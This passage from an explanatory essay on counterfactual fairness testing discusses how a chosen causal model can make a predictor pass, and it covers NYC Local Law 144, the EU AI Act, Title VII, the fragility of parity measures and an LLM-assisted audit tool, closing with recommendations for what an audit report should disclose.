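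Loftus and colleagues suggest a way to make the disagreement explicit. If a predictor seems unfair because it uses a variable that is correlated with race but not caused by it, they would treat that variable as another protected attribute. With income protected too, only the last predictor in the table passes. But that predictor also leaves out the effect of income on scores among applicants of the same race, which someone concerned only with racial unfairness may not want.

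### An unknown answer or an incomplete question

The unknown correlation ρ between an applicant's standings in the two groups was a different kind of problem. What the applicant would have scored in group 1 had a definite answer, though nobody could observe it. With parental income, the question itself is ambiguous. Even somebody who could see that the applicant would score 1.7 with the same income and 2.2 with the higher one would have to ask which income was meant.

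An analyst who is missing a fact can look for more data, add an assumption or report bounds, but when the question is incomplete, somebody has to say what a change of race includes and defend that choice, largely on moral grounds. Reporting an interval from 1.7 to 2.2 in that case would wrongly suggest that it contains a single true value nobody has found yet.

Completing the question can also raise new questions of fact. If parental income is to change, we need to know what this family would have earned. The calculation above assumed that the family would keep its position relative to the group average, which is the same assumption, ρ = 1, applied to the parents.

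Sometimes the choice does not affect the verdict. The raw score X is unfair to the applicant whether or not the counterfactual changes her parents' income, so people who disagree about what race is can still agree that the score is unfair.

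## What can an auditor or regulator conclude from a passed test?

The company that sells the predictor often chooses the causal model used to test it. An auditor can then conclude from a passed test only that the predictor is fair if the company's model is right.

### Choosing the model to suit the product

Suppose two companies sell admissions software to law schools, and average test scores again differ by 1.5 points between the groups. The first company ranks applicants by the raw score X. It submits a causal model in which parents' education, which nobody recorded, accounts for the whole gap. Changing an applicant's group in this model does not change her score, so X passes. The second company ranks applicants by X − 1.5A. It submits a model without hidden causes, in which group membership causes the whole gap, so X − 1.5A passes too.

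Both models fit the data perfectly, and neither company has misreported anything. Suppose group membership actually causes t points of the gap. Moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 then changes the first prediction by t and the second by t − 1.5, so at least one prediction changes by 0.75 points or more. A regulator needs both reports to learn that at least one product is unfair, and even then can't tell which one.

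Any predictor of the form X − cA passes under a model in which A adds c points to X, so a company can build its product first and then pick a causal model under which the product passes. An analyst who tries several defensible models and stops at the first good result does much the same thing, even without intending to deceive anyone. In the simulated audit in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, a classifier looked very unfair or almost perfectly fair depending on one restriction on the graph.

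A regulator could make companies commit to a causal model before they train the predictor, though a company could still choose one that favors it. Or the regulator could prescribe one causal model for a whole industry. That would treat competitors alike, but if the model were wrong, every verdict would rest on the same mistake.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Neither New York City's hiring law, nor the EU AI Act, nor US discrimination law requires a counterfactual fairness test.

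Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. At a minimum, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, and then an impact ratio:

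$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

This amounts to a check of demographic parity, with the same blind spots. In the example where X = A + U and the groups are of equal size, about 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1 have raw scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.45. For X − A, the ratio is 1.00 whether or not the score is fair to individuals. The ratio is also 1.00 for the unfair raw score in the disability example with a cutoff of 2.

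The rule sets no minimum ratio. In one of its worked examples, a tool scores candidates for "culture fit" and puts 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The employer has to publish that ratio, but the rule does not forbid using the tool.

The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in it. This independence would matter even more for a causal test, which requires more choices from the auditor than an impact ratio does. The few choices in an impact ratio include which data to use. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributes its own, and the pooled ratio can hide a bad ratio at one of them.

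The listed calculations are a minimum, so an employer could add a counterfactual test to the audit but could not use it in place of the ratios.

The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may be getting stronger. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff and a new commissioner, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making.

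### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. It does not specify a measure of fairness. Developers must also consider "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A causal graph would be one way to state such assumptions, but the article does not require one.

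Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the developer to describe, in the technical documentation, the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and to include signed and dated test reports. A counterfactual fairness test could be one of those metrics. The choice of model matters most here, because the developer picks the metric, builds the causal model and writes the documentation. *It's complicated* (2025) describes the Act as combining traditional non-discrimination law with fairness concepts from machine learning, which leaves a good deal to interpretation.

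Most fairness tests need a record of each person's protected attribute, but European data protection law restricts such records for attributes like ethnic origin. A new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows developers of high-risk systems to process this data as an exception, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 8, 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems that follow an official technical standard will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published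 only the standard on quality management, so a later one could still favor a particular fairness measure.

### US discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It allows two main kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, a worker argues that the employer treated her worse because of one of these traits. In a disparate-impact claim, she argues that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a group, and the employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary.

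Courts often use a "but-for" test to decide whether a trait caused a decision. Under this test, a worker's sex caused the decision if the outcome would have been different but for the worker's sex. Under Title VII, it can also be enough that sex was a motivating factor. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. It gave the example of two employees who are both attracted to men and alike in everything except sex. If the employer fires only the man for that attraction, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

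The Court's but-for test sounds like counterfactual fairness but is closer to switching the protected attribute A and keeping the other features X fixed. Laura Webb's CV got the same score under a man's name, so her sex was not a but-for cause of the score, even though the screening system was counterfactually unfair to her. An employer would reply that it was not responsible for her lacking the master's degree she would have had as a man.

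Using a counterfactually fair predictor may even be illegal. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. X − A makes such an adjustment, so an employer who used it to rank job applicants would probably be breaking the law, however good the causal model.

Counterfactual evidence fits disparate-impact claims somewhat better, because these claims concern a practice's effects on groups. But the usual evidence for them compares selection rates. New York's impact ratio follows the employee-selection guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below four-fifths generally counted as a sign of adverse impact.

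An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo of June 2026 went further and argued that this enforcement contradicts Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, because Title VII has expressly provided for them since 1991 and neither document can repeal it. But if agencies pursue only disparate treatment, they will need evidence from switching tests rather than from counterfactual fairness tests.

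### Are the alternatives safer?

A parity measure needs no counterfactuals, so a company can't pass it by choosing a convenient causal model. It can still mislead if the data are flawed. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes and colleagues looked for three flaws in 14 benchmark datasets:

- In 69% of the datasets, the recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters, as when a firm uses performance reviews to measure the quality of its employees.
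- In 85%, the data cover only selected people.
- In 85%, the institution's other policies affect the outcome. A bank that charges some borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default, for example.

Every dataset had at least one of these flaws, and 61% had all three. (The published percentages fit 13 datasets better than 14.)

They trained logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision tree classifiers to satisfy various parity measures. For each flaw, they set a limit, such as 5% of recorded outcomes being wrong. They then used a solver to find the largest possible unfairness among the causal models that fit the data within that limit. The solver needs only the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction.

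Predictive parity, which compares the outcomes of people who received the same prediction, was the most fragile measure. Equalized odds, which compares the predictions for people with the same outcome, was less fragile but could still fail badly. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, allowing for up to 5% wrong outcomes and 5% missing people was enough to raise the worst case to the largest value the measure can take. An auditor who can't rule out flaws of that size can conclude almost nothing from a passed test.

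These are worst cases, and real errors may do much less harm. The worst cases are probably so severe partly because some subgroups are small. Women with high incomes make up less than 4% of the Adult records, so if 5% of the outcomes were wrong, the errors could in principle include all of these women.

Demographic parity was the most robust. It does not use the outcome, so errors in the outcome can't affect it. People missing from the data can affect it, but only by a limited amount. If a school admits half of each group in its data, the groups are of equal size, and 5% of people are missing, the true gap in admission rates is at most 5 percentage points. The auditor can therefore trust the measurement fairly well, but it compares only groups.

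Paired-application experiments, such as correspondence audits with swapped names, also don't need a causal model, and they test an employer's real decisions. But a pass applies only to the marker tested, such as a name, and a company that ran the experiment itself could make a pass more likely by choosing names that few people associate with any group.

| Evidence | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
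|---|---|---|
| Parity measure | Equal rates among the people in the data | Unfairness to individuals, effects of selection |
| Paired applications | No reaction to the marker tested | Effects of group membership on the rest of the record |
| Counterfactual fairness test | Fairness to individuals if the model is right | Any error in the model |

An auditor could reasonably ask for all three, since a company can't use its causal model to explain away different responses to the same CV under two names.

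### An automated audit report

Software now makes causal audits easy to produce. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FAIRMIND, a tool that splits the gap between two groups in a dataset into direct, indirect and spurious effects, then uses a language model to write the report. The user supplies the data and names the outcome, the protected attribute, the common causes and the intermediate variables. The tool assumes no hidden common causes between these groups of variables. Its results are averages, so they could not establish counterfactual fairness even if every assumption held.

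The paper analyzes the effect of sex on low income in the Adult data twice, with different choices of variables.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Common causes | Education | Family relationship, native country |
| Intermediate variables | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Raw gap | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect of sex | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
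| Total effect of sex | Most of the gap | 0.5 points |

The first analysis attributes most of the gap to a direct effect of sex. The second finds "no substantial discrimination" and attributes nearly all of the gap to family relationship.

That second conclusion depends on treating family relationship as something sex does not affect. But the variable's categories include "husband" and "wife", and sex largely determines which of these a married person is. If the analyst treated family relationship as an intermediate variable instead, nearly the whole gap would probably count as an effect of sex, since native country explains almost none of it. The same paper treats family relationship as an intermediate variable in another example, where race is the protected attribute.

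The tool also has a statistical problem, because it compares men and women within each category and the husband category contains hardly any women. For a combination of values that nobody in the data has, its smoothing method assumes a 50% chance of low income. Husbands are the largest category, so much of the comparison may rest on this assumption. Smoothing may also explain why the raw gap differs between the two analyses, since that gap is the difference between two proportions and should not depend on the choice of other variables.

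A careful reader of the automated report could learn which variables the user called common causes, but not that one of those choices may have reversed the conclusion. The published prompt instructs the language model to refer to the common causes and intermediate variables by name, interpret each effect in terms of potential discrimination, and explain which effect mainly drives the gap. It does not require the model to state the assumption of no hidden causes, the reasons for giving each variable its role, or the results if the roles were assigned differently. It also restricts the model to the information in the results file.

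FAIRMIND does the arithmetic reliably, so leaving that part to it is otherwise sensible. When Berarducci and colleagues instead gave a language model the raw records of 395 students, it miscalculated the total effect and drew a wrong conclusion about the intermediate variable. FAIRMIND could easily add its assumptions to the results file and rerun the analysis with each doubtful variable assigned its other possible role.

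### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge a verdict only with enough information to question the model behind it. For a counterfactual fairness test, the report would have to include at least the following:

1. The causal graph, with a reason for each arrow that the analyst left out, since a missing arrow is what makes a variable safe to use. The report should name who chose the graph and whether they chose it before they saw the results. If the attribute is race or sex, it should also define what the change includes, such as whether parental income changes too.
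2. The equations and the distribution of the background variables, including the correlation ρ between a person's standings in the two groups. An analyst who fits X = A + U has assumed ρ = 1 and should say so.
3. How people came to be in the data, and which population the verdict is meant to cover. A test on enrolled students does not automatically extend to applicants, or to people whom the attribute kept from applying.
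4. Every rival model that the analyst tried, including those under which the predictor failed, and any ranges or sensitivity curves. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to begin with few assumptions and then add more, so that they can see which ones drive the result. In their analysis of the COMPAS data on reoffending, deleting a single arrow turned a range of possible false negative rates into one exact figure.
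5. The assumption whose failure would reverse the verdict, and how far it would have to fail. The company that sells the raw score X could report that, with a tolerance of 0.1 points, its product passes only if group membership causes at most 0.1 of the 1.5-point gap. A regulator who thinks that group membership causes even a tenth of the gap would then know to reject the verdict.
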